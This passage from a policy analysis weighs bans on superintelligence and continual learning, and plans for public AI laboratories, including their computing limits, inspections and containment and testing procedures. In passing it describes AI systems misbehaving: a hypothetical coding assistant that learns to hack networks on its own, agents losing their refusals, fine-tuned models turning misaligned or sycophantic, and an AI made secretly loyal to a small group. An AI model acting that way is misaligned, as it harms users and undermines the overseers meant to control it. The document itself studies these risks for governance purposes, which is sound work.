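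The other two proposals are national bills. Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress on 23 September 2026. Two weeks earlier, the Labour MP Alex Sobel presented the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill in Britain. UK Parliament (2026) lists it as a Ten Minute Rule motion, which lets a backbencher argue for a new bill in a short speech. ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill* explains that the campaign group drafted the bill with help from a parliamentary lawyer.

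| Proposal | What it prohibits | Who would enforce it | Penalties | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence | Developing superintelligence | Nobody named | None | On scientific consensus and public support |
| MIRI agreement | Large training runs and research towards superintelligence | A coalition led by the US and China | Sanctions on states; disruption of projects as a last resort | When AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous |
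| Sanders-Casar bill | Developing or deploying superintelligence; advanced AI development during a pause | A new federal department | Up to 20 years in prison; forced dissolution of companies | The ban is permanent; the pause ends once the department has set rules |
| UK bill | Developing, deploying or operating superintelligence; automated AI research | The Home Secretary | Up to life in prison; fines of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater | No end date |

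None of the four was in force in December 2026. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) considered the American bill unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress, despite support from some employees of AI companies. Unless both chambers pass it before the current Congress ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again. According to Figueiredo's *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), the British government will not back Sobel's bill, which it does not consider the "right approach", but is exploring narrower measures. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that private members' bills very rarely become law.

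Even if a government adopted the Statement word for word, it would do little about a system like CodeBot, which becomes skilled at burglary but not superintelligent. If a learning system became superintelligent in use, its owner could argue that nobody had developed a superintelligence, only an ordinary product that kept improving. The other three proposals are specific enough to test in more detail.

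### The MIRI agreement and how countries would check it

Scher and colleagues would limit the computing used for training, measured in FLOP, a count of arithmetic operations. They would ban training a new model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, about a third of what DeepSeek used for V3, and modifying an existing model with more than 10²³ FLOP. Any training run above 10²² FLOP would need permission.

To enforce these limits, governments would need to know where the chips are. Within 120 days, each country would locate every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, and place it in a declared facility. Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory to the data centre, and countries would give at least 14 days' notice before moving any.

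Inspectors would then check what the chips were doing, especially whether they were training a new model or only running an existing one. At first the inspectors would need physical access. Secure monitoring mechanisms inside the chips could eventually replace some inspections, but Scher and colleagues think the mechanisms would take two to five years to develop.

A developer planning a medium-sized training run would first hand over all the code and data. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve the run in writing, and would allow only methods on an agreed list. During the run, the coalition's technical body could ask for copies of the model and order a pause if it saw worrying abilities.

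The agreement also restricts research, because better methods would undermine the limits. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, in a little over four years, a training run too small to need permission could produce a model as capable as one that was illegal to train at the start. They propose checking compliance through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence gathering. This may be feasible because, by their estimate, only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to such research.

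The agreement defines a training run to include fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and any other process that optimises a model's weights, so it covers weight-based learning after release. The duty to hand over the training data beforehand would be especially awkward for a system that learns from its users, because the data would not exist yet. Read literally, the agreement would forbid any such system whose training exceeded 10²² FLOP, unless the technical body made an exception.

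Smaller learning systems could escape the training limits. Sixteen H100s training continuously would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP. The definition doesn't specify when one run ends and the next begins, so a company could treat each day's update as a separate run and never need permission. The limits also don't apply to storage-based learning, which doesn't change the weights. Whether the agreement covered CodeBot would depend on how its developer updated it and how much computing this took, not on what it had learned.

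Continual learning could also make the inspections harder. An inspector who finds chips training a model while running it could normally treat the training as suspicious, but a weight-based learner does both all the time. Scher and colleagues warn that methods that make much better use of fine-tuning would be a major risk to the agreement, and a successful form of continual learning could be one of them.

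### Systems that "can easily be modified"

The Sanders-Casar bill would ban superintelligence permanently and pause the development of other advanced AI. Once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules, developers would need its approval before deploying advanced systems.

The sponsors have defined superintelligence in more than one way. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) noted that they had not yet released the bill's full text when they announced it on 3 September. A summary from that time, the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines it as any system that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that "can easily be modified to exhibit" such capabilities. The announcement of the bill's introduction, reprinted in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce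 Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, describes a system that exceeds people across most domains and does not mention modification. The later wording may only be an abbreviation, but a law based on it would require greater capability and would not cover systems that could easily be modified to reach it.

Without the phrase about modification, a company could sell a model slightly below the legal limit and leave customers to improve it. The phrase would require regulators to consider what the model could become, which is the right question for a system that keeps learning. However, it leaves open how regulators should determine this.

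A general-purpose assistant might be less capable than people at release and overtake them after working for a million customers for a year. The developer might argue that the assistant was not easy to modify, since nobody else could reproduce that experience. A prosecutor might reply that it was easy, because the developer only had to leave the assistant switched on. The phrase also leaves open whether a system that changes itself has been "modified", or whether somebody has to modify it deliberately.

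It is also difficult to decide when the test should apply. If it applies at release, regulators have to predict what the system will learn. Scher and colleagues concede that nobody can confidently predict a new model's abilities before training, and later learning from unknown users seems no easier to forecast. Such an uncertain prediction would be a weak basis for a prison sentence. If the test applies continuously, the developer would know more but might discover only afterwards that its product had become illegal.

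Clearer wording might cover capabilities that a system "can acquire through its ordinary operation, or through changes costing less than a stated sum". The first half would explicitly address continual learning, and the second would give courts a figure to apply to fine-tuning. If that figure were low, a wealthy customer might still be able to pay for the changes needed to add a dangerous capability, but a high figure might outlaw many useful models.

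CodeBot would probably fall outside either version of the permanent ban, because it is dangerous in only one field. The rest of the bill might still cover it, since the department would monitor frontier systems (the most advanced ones) throughout their lives and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks. Removing a learned ability may be difficult, but restoring a snapshot from before CodeBot learned to break into computers would be more reliable than trying to train the ability away.

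The penalties are severe enough to make vague wording a serious problem. Individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face a "corporate death penalty", which according to MeriTalk means losing their charter and closing permanently.

### Whether a ban can act early enough

*The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)*, an essay published in September 2025, criticises bans defined by the disaster they are meant to prevent. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across all kinds of mental work.) If a law prohibits whatever leads to human extinction, nobody can prove a breach until it is too late to enforce the law. The essay points to nuclear controls, which use quantities that inspectors can measure, such as 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of highly enriched uranium.

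The lawyer also expects companies to exploit a vague rule, as multinationals do with tax law, and to treat any fines as a business expense. The EU's AI Act offers little reassurance because it prohibits selling and using certain systems but not developing them. The essay therefore recommends strict liability, which requires no proof of intent, for building a system that crosses a precise threshold, such as being able to copy itself or acquire resources on a large scale.

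Both bills refer to what a system is capable of, so a prosecutor would not have to wait for the disaster, and the objection is too strong if applied to them literally. But no one can safely test whether an AI could overthrow a government, and convincing evidence might appear only when it tried. The delay is worse for a system that keeps learning, because it may have changed since its last test.

Supporters of a ban can reply that the law should also control precursors, the abilities and resources someone would need to build a superintelligence. In an interview reported by California Insider, Andrea Miotti of ControlAI argues that governments can restrict precursors while leaving many specialised uses of AI alone. The MIRI agreement treats computing power as a precursor, and the UK bill adds skills and a type of research.

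### Precursors in the UK bill

ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines an AI system partly by its ability to adapt in ways that its developers have not fully specified. It defines a superintelligence as an AI system that can seriously damage national security by defeating or evading the government, armed forces, intelligence services or police. The bill would make it a crime to develop a superintelligence intentionally or recklessly, or to deploy or operate one intentionally.

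The word "operate" matters for systems that keep learning, because a lawful product could become a superintelligence in use. The company would then commit an offence by intentionally continuing to run it, and each day would count as a new offence. A ban on development alone might not cover this, because the product was still lawful when the company finished developing it.

The draft names four precursor skills: breaking into computer systems, manipulating people into harmful actions, acquiring financial resources, and developing high-risk technology such as biological weapons. A system has one of these skills only if it can act without meaningful human direction. CodeBot would have the first skill once it could break into networks by itself.

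Ministers would have to write rules requiring developers to avoid materially improving these skills in their systems. Developers would have to filter training data and ensure that fine-tuning and reinforcement do not reward the skills. They would also have to watch for abilities that could transfer, as when better programming makes a system better at hacking. These requirements would make it harder for CodeBot's developer to claim that it had only trained a coding assistant.

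If CodeBot nevertheless became much better at hacking, a court would presume that the developer's activities had created a substantial risk of producing a superintelligence. To convict the developer of recklessness, the prosecution would still have to show that the developer had failed to consider the risk or had unreasonably gone ahead despite it. A breach of the rules on precautions would normally be enough to show this, if the breach contributed to the risk.

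If a precursor skill reached or approached a level that threatened national security, the Home Secretary could order the developer to stop or restrict the system without waiting for a conviction, even if the developer had broken no rule. Each order would last up to six months, and the Home Secretary would have to explain any renewal to Parliament. Of the powers in the four proposals, this one best suits a system that was lawful when released and became dangerous by learning.

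Someone would first have to notice the change. Inspectors could demand access to a developer's systems and test them, but the draft leaves any routine testing to later regulations. The draft also defines an improvement as "material" if an expert would consider it a meaningful increase in the skill, but it doesn't specify which earlier version to use for comparison. If CodeBot changed a little each day, its developer could say that no update was material. Regulations could prevent this by requiring comparison with the version at release.

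The draft would require ministers to create a scheme that encouraged developers to report unintended results without fear of prosecution, provided they had taken the prescribed precautions. A company that discovered what CodeBot had learned would then have a reason to report it.

The draft treats automated AI research separately, as an "accelerant" that would make superintelligence more likely. Anyone who pursued systems that substantially direct such research without a person approving each important stage would commit a crime and could be imprisoned for life. The prohibition might cover the self-editing experiment by Fan and colleagues, because the model chose changes to its own weights. It probably would not cover Cursor's learning agents, because Cursor's engineers designed the rewards and the training method. Noeri's system might avoid the prohibition if a person approved each change,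 even without understanding it.

Human direction of this kind does not limit what a system can learn. Engineers could choose the training method and still produce a system that drifted far from its tested version. The rules on precursor skills might then apply, but only if the drift involved one of those skills. They would not cover a tool that became racist or started to flatter its users.

The comparison with nuclear material also has limits. Inspectors can weigh plutonium, and the amount does not grow with use. They have no equally reliable way to measure an AI system's ability to manipulate people, which may increase while the system is talking to customers. Precursor rules can take effect earlier than a ban on superintelligence alone, but only if systems are measured repeatedly.

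### Testing a rule against unbounded learning

A legislature could instead prohibit the kind of learning that makes release tests unreliable. A first draft might read: "No one may sell or operate a high-risk AI system whose weights can change without limit after release." This would still allow frozen models and bounded updates. Deciding which systems are high-risk is a separate problem.

A company could evade this draft by releasing new versions more often. At the five-hour cycle Cursor uses for its coding agent, a company could release roughly 1,750 versions a year, and each would comply because its weights never changed after release. To close this gap, the law would have to count a new version as an update if it had learned from the use of an earlier one.

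A company could also freeze the weights and let the system save what it learns elsewhere. The draft would not cover the coding agent that Shao and colleagues tested, although the agent refused far fewer harmful requests once it had its notes on software repair. Extending the rule to all storage would ban even a text file of a team's formatting preferences. Exempting readable notes would allow that file, but it would also allow the agent's repair notes. Inspectors would have to test the whole system with its memory loaded.

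The developer might sell a frozen model and supply tools that let customers retrain their own copies, much as Trajectory does with open models. The law would then have to apply to whoever ran the updates, and perhaps to anyone who knowingly supplied the tools for an illegal system.

These repairs produce a second draft: "No one may operate a high-risk AI system if what it has learned in use has changed it beyond set limits since its last full test, whether that learning is stored in its weights, a new version or memory." This draft is harder to evade, but it is close to an approval rule, because someone has to set the limits, measure the change and carry out the full test. Counting altered weights isn't enough to measure the change, because small edits can have large effects.

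A stricter rule would be easier to enforce. It could require the developer of a high-risk system to keep the weights fixed between full tests, leave at least three months between releases, and delete anything the system had stored at the end of each task. Inspectors could check that a digital fingerprint of the running system's weights matched that of the tested version, instead of judging how far the system had drifted. The developer could still train each new version on records of how consenting customers used the last one.

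Under this rule, the system could not remember a customer from one day to the next, so the rule suits only the most dangerous systems. It would also delay useful repairs, such as Cursor's correction of its agent's habit of avoiding risky edits. The law should at least let a company return immediately to a previously tested version, as OpenAI did when it withdrew the sycophantic version of GPT-4o. If the law exempted safety fixes more broadly, a company could describe almost any update as a fix.

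### Lost benefits

Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement would give up some benefits of AI. People could continue to use existing models, and the technical body could make exceptions, such as for self-driving cars and medicine. This would preserve much of what AI offers today, but not the improvements larger models might bring.

A ban on learning after release would forgo fewer benefits at present. The measured gains from Cursor's coding agent were small, and customers could still buy new snapshots. If Patel is right that many jobs can't be learned from notes, the ban will forgo more as the technology improves. A ban limited to the riskiest systems would at least still allow learning in factory cameras and code-suggestion tools.

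The UK bill could do more immediate harm because it makes no general exception for defensive work. A security company that deliberately made its AI better at breaking into computers could commit an offence, even if it wanted to find and repair flaws. The draft specifically rules out good intentions as a defence. Kapoor and Narayanan oppose this kind of restriction and prefer to strengthen society's defences.

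Scher and colleagues reply that some attacks, possibly including those with biological weapons, will be cheap to carry out and almost impossible to defend against. Even where defenders can eventually win, attackers may have better tools for a time. This is a good argument against relying on defence alone, but a weaker one for prohibiting tools that find software flaws, since the company that finds a flaw can often fix it. A licence for supervised defensive work would be a sensible addition to the UK bill.

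### Rivals abroad

A country that bans a technology on its own may only let others overtake it. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. An agreement between the two countries without worldwide enforcement might last a couple of years before someone else caught up.

They conclude that a ban must be global. The two bills would make this an aim of foreign policy, and the British one would require ministers to meet on it every six months. The prospects for a global ban are poor for now. Global News' *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up* reports that President Trump told the United Nations in September 2026 that the United States "rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control AI". Scher and colleagues themselves propose starting with transparency and confidence-building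 measures, because governments do not yet have the political will for the full agreement.

The objection is strongest against a national ban on superintelligence, because a dangerous enough system would threaten everyone wherever it was built. It has less force against a ban on operating unbounded learners within a country's borders. If such a system might corrupt a hospital's records or discriminate against job applicants, a country would protect its own residents by excluding it, even if neighbouring countries allowed it. Domestic companies might gain less experience than foreign rivals, but they could still learn from the use of their snapshots.

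A national law would have to cover foreign services as well as domestic companies. The UK draft applies only if a substantial part of the relevant work takes place in Britain. A company that ran and updated a learning system on foreign servers might argue that its British customers were not enough to bring it within the law.

### Open-weight models and secret training

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, and governments can't recall the copies. Published training methods are good enough to turn some of these models into continual learners. Scher and colleagues therefore would let people keep using existing models but limit later training to 10²³ FLOP, with the aim of preventing large modifications.

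Small modifications can still be harmful. Betley and colleagues made models broadly misaligned by training them on only 6,000 examples. Training of that size would probably require thousands of times less computing than the agreement's lowest limit. This does not defeat the agreement's main purpose, because the result would not be a superintelligence, but it does make a limit on computing a poor defence against a learner that loses its safeguards.

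Enforcement also depends on how many chips are in one place. Scher and colleagues think that a data centre with 100,000 advanced chips would be hard to hide and that intelligence agencies could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect clusters of fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. A ban could therefore be fairly effective against a learning system that served millions of people, but much less effective against a modified open model run in a small office. Prohibiting companies from selling or hosting these modified models would reduce their use but not eliminate them.

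Searching for violators could threaten freedom, because a government that tracks chips and monitors researchers could use the same powers against its opponents. Scher and colleagues admit this, but argue that an uncontrolled race is more dangerous because it might leave one to ten people in control of superintelligence. Multilateral control, narrow legal powers and openness could reduce abuse. The danger of such a race may justify intrusive checks to prevent superintelligence, but it does not justify them for every product that learns. A rule against continual learning should begin with companies that operate large services, because inspectors can examine those services without monitoring people's own computers.

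### Conditions for lifting a ban

A temporary ban may last indefinitely if nobody can agree whether its exit condition has been met. The Statement on Superintelligence requires scientific consensus and public support but does not name who would decide whether they exist. The Sanders-Casar pause has a clearer condition, since people can see whether a department is operating and has written its rules. But the department could exist for years without knowing how to predict what a learning system will do.

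The MIRI agreement suggests several conditions for ending the halt, including a years-long record of solving AI alignment problems and strong controls on misuse. Scher and colleagues think meeting them could take decades. They prefer to prepare for a long halt because governments could shorten it later, whereas a five-year pause might end before the problem was solved. They also recognise that leaders might abandon the agreement if they came to fear a secret project more than the technology.

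A ban on continual learning could have a more specific condition, such as requiring developers to show that tests of a snapshot correctly predicted how the system would behave after another six months of learning, in several kinds of work. An independent body could repeat the tests and publish the failures. Results from simple learners would help, but they might not apply to the systems the law considered most dangerous.

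Someone would therefore have to run those dangerous systems to gather the evidence, but a ban on all training and research would prohibit this. Unless the law exempted at least one supervised laboratory, developers might never be able to meet the condition for lifting the ban.

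## Reserving development for public or scientific institutions

Under reserved development, only supervised laboratories would be allowed to build the riskiest AI systems that keep learning. Most plans for such laboratories, like the proposed bans, concern advanced AI in general, so applying them to continual learning is an inference.

### Competing laboratories and exclusive ones

People often call a public AI laboratory a "CERN for AI", after the particle physics laboratory that European governments founded in 1954. Some plans would have the laboratory compete with companies, which could still build whatever they liked. Others would give it a legal monopoly, and only these plans would reserve development for a public institution. CERN has no legal monopoly, but hardly anyone else could afford its largest collider. Several companies can already afford to train leading AI models, so an AI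 laboratory would need a law to keep them out.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, supports the idea. At Davos in January 2026, Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked him whether he would support a pause in building bigger models if every other company agreed to one. The blog post *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026) quotes his answer from Robert Wright's newsletter. He said "I think so", and described "an international CERN equivalent for AI" in which the best researchers would take the last steps to AGI together, perhaps with philosophers, economists and social scientists. But he thought a pause by one country, or even by the whole West, would be "no use unless the whole world agrees". Wright comments that it was easy for Hassabis to support a pause on that condition, since nobody expects the other companies to agree soon.

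Hassabis's plan would have an effect similar to a legal ban on private laboratories if every company joined, but he did not call for such a law. *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Hassabis, in another talk at Davos, listed continual learning among the abilities AI still lacks. Neither account describes him connecting that gap to the international laboratory.

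Three proposals for public AI development would not stop companies from selling systems that keep learning. *CERN for AI*, a 2024 report by Juijn, Pataki and colleagues for the Centre for Future Generations, calls for a European laboratory that can compete in the market for large general-purpose models. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, proposes a competing laboratory built in partnership by "bridge powers", countries with considerable AI talent and computing power but not enough to keep up with the US and China alone. *On the Need for an AI Public Option* (Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders, 2023) suggests an American government model that small businesses and non-profits could build on.

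### Membership, money and control

In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) propose giving one institution a worldwide monopoly on building advanced AI. Training a model elsewhere with more than a set amount of computing would be illegal, and they suggest a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. Any country could join by treaty and share the benefits, but only selected researchers would work on the most advanced systems. They would work in separate groups at a guarded site with no internet connection, and their contracts would bar them from taking similar jobs afterwards. *Taking control* (2023), which makes the same proposal, also calls for regular tests of the site's security. Hausenloy and colleagues give no budget and leave aside whether the plan is politically feasible.

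MAGIC would start with models about as capable as existing ones and develop stronger ones only after proving the first ones safe. This plan is hard to apply to a system that keeps learning, because the system may become more capable without anyone deciding to develop a stronger model.

*An international project to develop AGI*, by Forethought, which researches the transition to advanced AI, proposes a project modelled on Intelsat, the organisation that set up the first global satellite communications network. The founders would be the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea, which are essential to the supply of chips. One or more companies would build the AI under contract. Members would need the project's approval for any other training run above 10²⁷ FLOP.

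Votes would be allocated according to investment. The US would hold 52% of the votes, so it could win any ordinary vote alone, and the other eight founders would share 15%. Major decisions, such as when to release a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, so any four founders could block one. Forethought accepts that this leaves most of the world's people with little influence, but doubts that the US would settle for less. Voting at CERN is more equal, with one vote for each of its 23 member states, according to the think tank Chatham House.

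| Plan | Members | Money | Control | Access | Exclusive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Any country that signs the treaty | Member states; no budget given | The consortium, under its members | Members share vetted results | Yes, above 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Intelsat for AGI | Nine founders; others may invest | Shares for countries and companies | Votes by investment, 52% for the US | Members share profits; others in good standing can buy the use of released models | Yes, above 10²⁷ FLOP, unless the project approves |
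| European CERN for AI | EU and EEA countries, the UK, Switzerland and Canada | €30–35 billion over three years, from the EU, governments and private partners | A board of member countries, with two expert boards | Participating governments and businesses share the benefits | No |
| Bridge-power partnership | Mid-sized economies outside the US and China | Members' money, chips, data or staff | Appointed leaders under member oversight | Licences, perhaps in proportion to contributions | No |

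*Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) sets out a structure for the European plan. Programme directors would have wide freedom to fund outside teams, as they do at America's ARPA research agencies. In-house teams would do the work that needs close cooperation or tighter security. Juijn and colleagues propose putting the researchers in one place and the computers in one to five others, and keeping work open when that is responsible and secure when necessary. An AI that keeps learning and is dangerous enough to reserve for public or scientific institutions would belong with the in-house teams.

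The European budget is €10–12 billion a year. Abecassis and colleagues put American companies' expected spending on AI infrastructure at over $300 billion in 2025 alone, so a competing laboratory would need cheaper methods or a niche. A laboratory with a monopoly would have an easier task because it would only need to be good enough for its own research.

Neither computing limit would do much to reserve learning systems for public or scientific institutions. On 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a small learning system could train for nearly two years before reaching MAGIC's limit and nearly two thousand years before reaching Forethought's. A law meant to reserve certain learning systems would therefore have to mention learning.

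Biosafety Level 4 laboratories, which handle the most dangerous viruses, may be a better model for such systems than CERN. *A Joint International AI Lab* (Cass-Beggs, da Mota and Reddy, 2025) looks to these laboratories and discusses how to prevent leaks and how a laboratory should respond to threats to global security. The comparison suits a learner because a virus can also change and multiply in the laboratory, unlike a particle collider. It suggests a looser kind of reservation as well, since several countries run such laboratories. A government could similarly let any public institution run learners if it met strict containment rules.

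### Why research might need unbounded learning

Open-ended research is the most common reason given for running unbounded learners, including in the scenario where companies mostly keep them internal. To bound a system, someone has to decide beforehand how far it may change. Cursor could do that for code suggestions, but it is harder for a research team, which is looking for something nobody knows yet.

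A laboratory looking for new antibiotics might let an AI system plan its experiments. Most will fail, and each failure should affect what the system tries next. If the bacteria turn out to have an unknown defence, the system may need to rethink the whole problem, which could make it very different from the version that passed its tests. Hassabis makes a similar point in Kahn's report, where he says that AI must come up with its own breakthrough conjectures to match human intelligence. He considers this much harder than settling conjectures people have already made.

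A frozen model that keeps good notes might still do most of this work, since it could record failed experiments and read about them before planning the next one. Narrow systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, have also produced important science without learning from their users. Hausenloy and colleagues expect MAGIC's earliest results to come from narrow systems too. The case for unbounded learning so far rests on an argument about what research is like, not on measured results. A reserved laboratory could test that argument by having a frozen model and a learning model plan the same experiments.

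### One learner from application to release

The antibiotic project shows how a reserved laboratory might handle a learning system. Hausenloy and colleagues do not discuss learning after release, so the procedure combines their security rules with what the experiments on drift suggest.

The research team would first submit an application for people outside the team to approve or reject. In it, the team would state what the system would learn from, whether its weights or only its notes would change, and which abilities it must not acquire, such as making bacteria more dangerous. The team would also have to explain why a frozen or bounded system wouldn't be enough, ideally with results from a trial.

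If they approved, the learner would run on computers with no internet connection, and staff would load the scientific literature by hand. The learner could send a robotic bench a fixed set of instructions, and a person would check its orders for new materials. Only one copy would learn, so a fault couldn't spread to others. After every 50 experiments, the staff would stop the learning and save a snapshot of the weights and memory, with a record of everything the system had seen since the previous snapshot. If they later found a fault, they could trace when it began and go back to an earlier snapshot.

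Testers would work on copies of the snapshot, so the learner would never experience the tests and couldn't learn from them what the testers are looking for. A copy might still guess, from its general knowledge, that it was being tested. The testers would load the memory, try the copy with its reasoning switched on and off, and watch it both answer questions and work as an agent, since earlier experiments found faults that showed up in only one of these conditions. They would compare the results with those of the version the laboratory started from.

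Thorough testing takes a lot of trials. If a snapshot has a chance q of helping with a forbidden request, the chance that it refuses n times in a row is

(1 − q)ⁿ.

To be 95% confident that q is below one in a thousand, the testers need about 3,000 trials that all end in refusal. The result no longer applies once learning resumes, so testing ten snapshots takes 30,000 trials. A laboratory without customers can pause the learner for a week to run them. It can also gather the evidence needed to lift a ban by letting one copy keep learning under supervision and checking whether the tests predicted how it changed.

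A release committee, separate from the research team, would then decide what to share outside the institution. It should usually share the findings and not the system. If the learner proposed three promising compounds, an outside laboratory could make and test them, and the scientists could publish the structures and measurements. Hospitals and drug companies would benefit without using the learner. If doctors also needed a prediction tool, the laboratory could train a small model on the measurements and freeze it. Sharing a snapshot's weights would be the riskiest choice, because whoever received them could start the learning again.

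Even findings need checking before they leave the laboratory. Hausenloy and colleagues want experts to vet MAGIC's research before even member countries see it. They worry about research methods in particular, because if MAGIC found a way to get the same ability from a smaller model, others might use it to make the largest models much more powerful. Text written by the learner may also carry hidden faults, as in the experiment with number sequences. The laboratory should therefore publish what its instruments measured and prevent other models from training on the learner's reports.

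Isolation also deprives a learning system of experience. Hausenloy and colleagues quote the head of Anthropic, who said a company has to deploy a model to a million people before it discovers some of the things the model can do. A sealed laboratory doesn't have that many users. This matters little for a system that learns from experiments on bacteria, but a coding assistant such as Composer would lose most of what it learns from. The laboratory could invite a few hundred outside programmers to use the assistant on site, but the assistant would learn more slowly and from less varied work.

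### Commercial pressure and pooled safety work

The best argument for giving one laboratory a monopoly is that it could stop for a month of tests without a rival overtaking it. This argument doesn't apply to laboratories that compete. A European institution trying to match OpenAI would face much the same pressure not to pause as OpenAI's other rivals.

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) casts doubt on how much it would help to merge all the leading projects in the US and allied countries into a monopoly. Teams inside the merged project could still race each other, and China might speed up in response. Competition can also make companies more careful, because they look for faults in each other's systems and publish safety research to seem responsible. Forethought thinks regulation could reduce the worst of the racing without a merger.

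A worldwide consortium like MAGIC would end the race with China if China joined. Regulators may also struggle to keep up with commercial systems that learn and change every day, whereas a laboratory can decide when its system learns.

Pooling safety work is especially attractive for systems that keep learning. If five companies each run one learner, each company sees only how its own learner drifts and may treat that record as a trade secret. One institution could start five learners from the same version, give some of them the same work and others different work, and find out which changes come from the work and which from chance. Chatham House reports a related argument that companies supply too few of the tools everyone needs, such as standard tests of model robustness.

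Hausenloy and colleagues concede that many groups with different approaches would probably make faster progress on safety than a single centre. As a compromise, they suggest a network of fewer than ten laboratories, each with its own scientific direction, although this would be harder to secure than a single centre.

Public control should also make the laboratory more accountable. A company answers mainly to its owners and customers, while Schneier and Sanders want public AI to respond to citizens and face political oversight. They admit that the US government is not "a perfect beacon of transparency". Accountability depends on how the laboratory is overseen. Under the European plan, two expert boards would check the work with feedback from the public, and member countries could act on what they found. A laboratory that reported only to a president or a defence minister would be nominally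 public, but most citizens would know less about it than about OpenAI.

### Power and the armed forces

Forethought objects to a single Western project mainly because it would concentrate power. The project would have more resources than any company has now and closer ties to the government. It would have no rivals with the skill to expose abuses and little need to sell its best systems, so everyone else would have to use weaker ones. In the worst case, a small group could use the project to take over the country, perhaps by making the AI secretly loyal to them. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* raises the possibility that the first project to build AGI could become a world government in practice if the advance were sudden enough.

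Continual learning could widen the gap between the AI that insiders can use and the version available to everyone else. Suppose a laboratory takes a snapshot of its learning system every three months and tests it for two months before releasing it. The public's version is two months behind the learning system on the day of release and five months behind just before the next release. If the system improves by r points a month, the laboratory's lead varies between 2r and 5r points. Longer tests make the released version safer but increase the lead.

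Forethought suggests several safeguards for a project with a monopoly on development. The project could do only the early training and the safety tests, and give a number of companies access to models almost as good as its best, which they would adapt and sell. It could also accept limits on making money, investing in the media and lobbying politicians. But while a company has to share its products to stay in business, a monopoly would share them only because of a policy, which it might ignore once it became powerful enough.

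Forethought concludes, with great uncertainty, that a single Western project is "probably net bad". This judgement depends partly on how likely other disasters are. Forethought puts the chance of a catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, and someone who thought it much higher might accept more concentration of power to reduce it. Forethought's Intelsat plan tentatively favours an international project, because a coalition of democracies would be harder for one leader to take over than a purely American project. Its author has since become more hesitant.

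A narrower monopoly would concentrate less power. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) summarises an argument for limiting only the most dangerous abilities, especially the ability to do AI research, while promoting helpful ones such as forecasting. If the law reserved only unbounded learners for the laboratory, companies could still build excellent frozen models, and their researchers would know enough to criticise the laboratory. If learners became far better than frozen models, this outside criticism would offer less protection and the monopoly would become more dangerous, but there would also be stronger reasons to keep learners off the market.

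Armed forces would probably take an interest in either kind of institution. In 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI, as *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) recounts. A public laboratory with that mission would be poorly suited to developing a system that needs frequent pauses. Forethought also expects that slowing down at the crucial moment would be politically harder for a project that governments had founded to beat China.

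A charter could forbid weapons work, but a government that owned the laboratory could amend the charter. Dividing control between countries is a stronger defence. Lawfare has published a proposal for the US and China to run the world's best AI laboratory together, so that both would obtain powerful AI at the same time and neither could use it to dominate the other. Each would presumably suspect the other of copying the work for its own army, so the laboratory would need joint teams and inspections to make the arrangement credible.

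The Intelsat plan would give every founder access to switches that disable the computers, and divide the encrypted weights between them. One way to do this is Shamir's secret sharing, which is easiest to understand with a straight line. Let the secret be 7, the height at which the line y = 7 + 3x crosses the vertical axis. One country receives the point (1, 10) and another receives (2, 13). Together they can draw the line and find the 7. One country alone can't, because lines through its point cross the axis at every possible height. A longer formula raises the number of countries needed. With

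f(x) = s + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³ + a₄x⁴ + a₅x⁵,

any six of the nine founders can recover the secret s, but five cannot. (Real systems use a form of arithmetic in which the shares reveal nothing else about s.)

The laboratory could encrypt each snapshot of the weights with a key that six founders had to unlock. This would protect stored weights better than weights in use, because the computers need the weights in usable form while the system is learning, and whoever controls those computers might be able to copy them. The laboratory would therefore still need guards from several countries around the running machine.

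### Secrecy, delay and a single point of failure

The secrecy that protects a laboratory from theft also hides its mistakes. Hausenloy and colleagues point to the Manhattan Project, which concealed its purpose from 1942 to 1946 although about 130,000 people worked on it at its peak. It is a doubtful model, since Soviet spies obtained its designs while the American public knew nothing about it. A laboratory for learning systems needs to hide its weights and its most dangerous methods, but it could publish its budget, its incidents, the number of snapshots that failed their tests and the reasons for each release. Inspectors with security clearance could check what it keeps secret.

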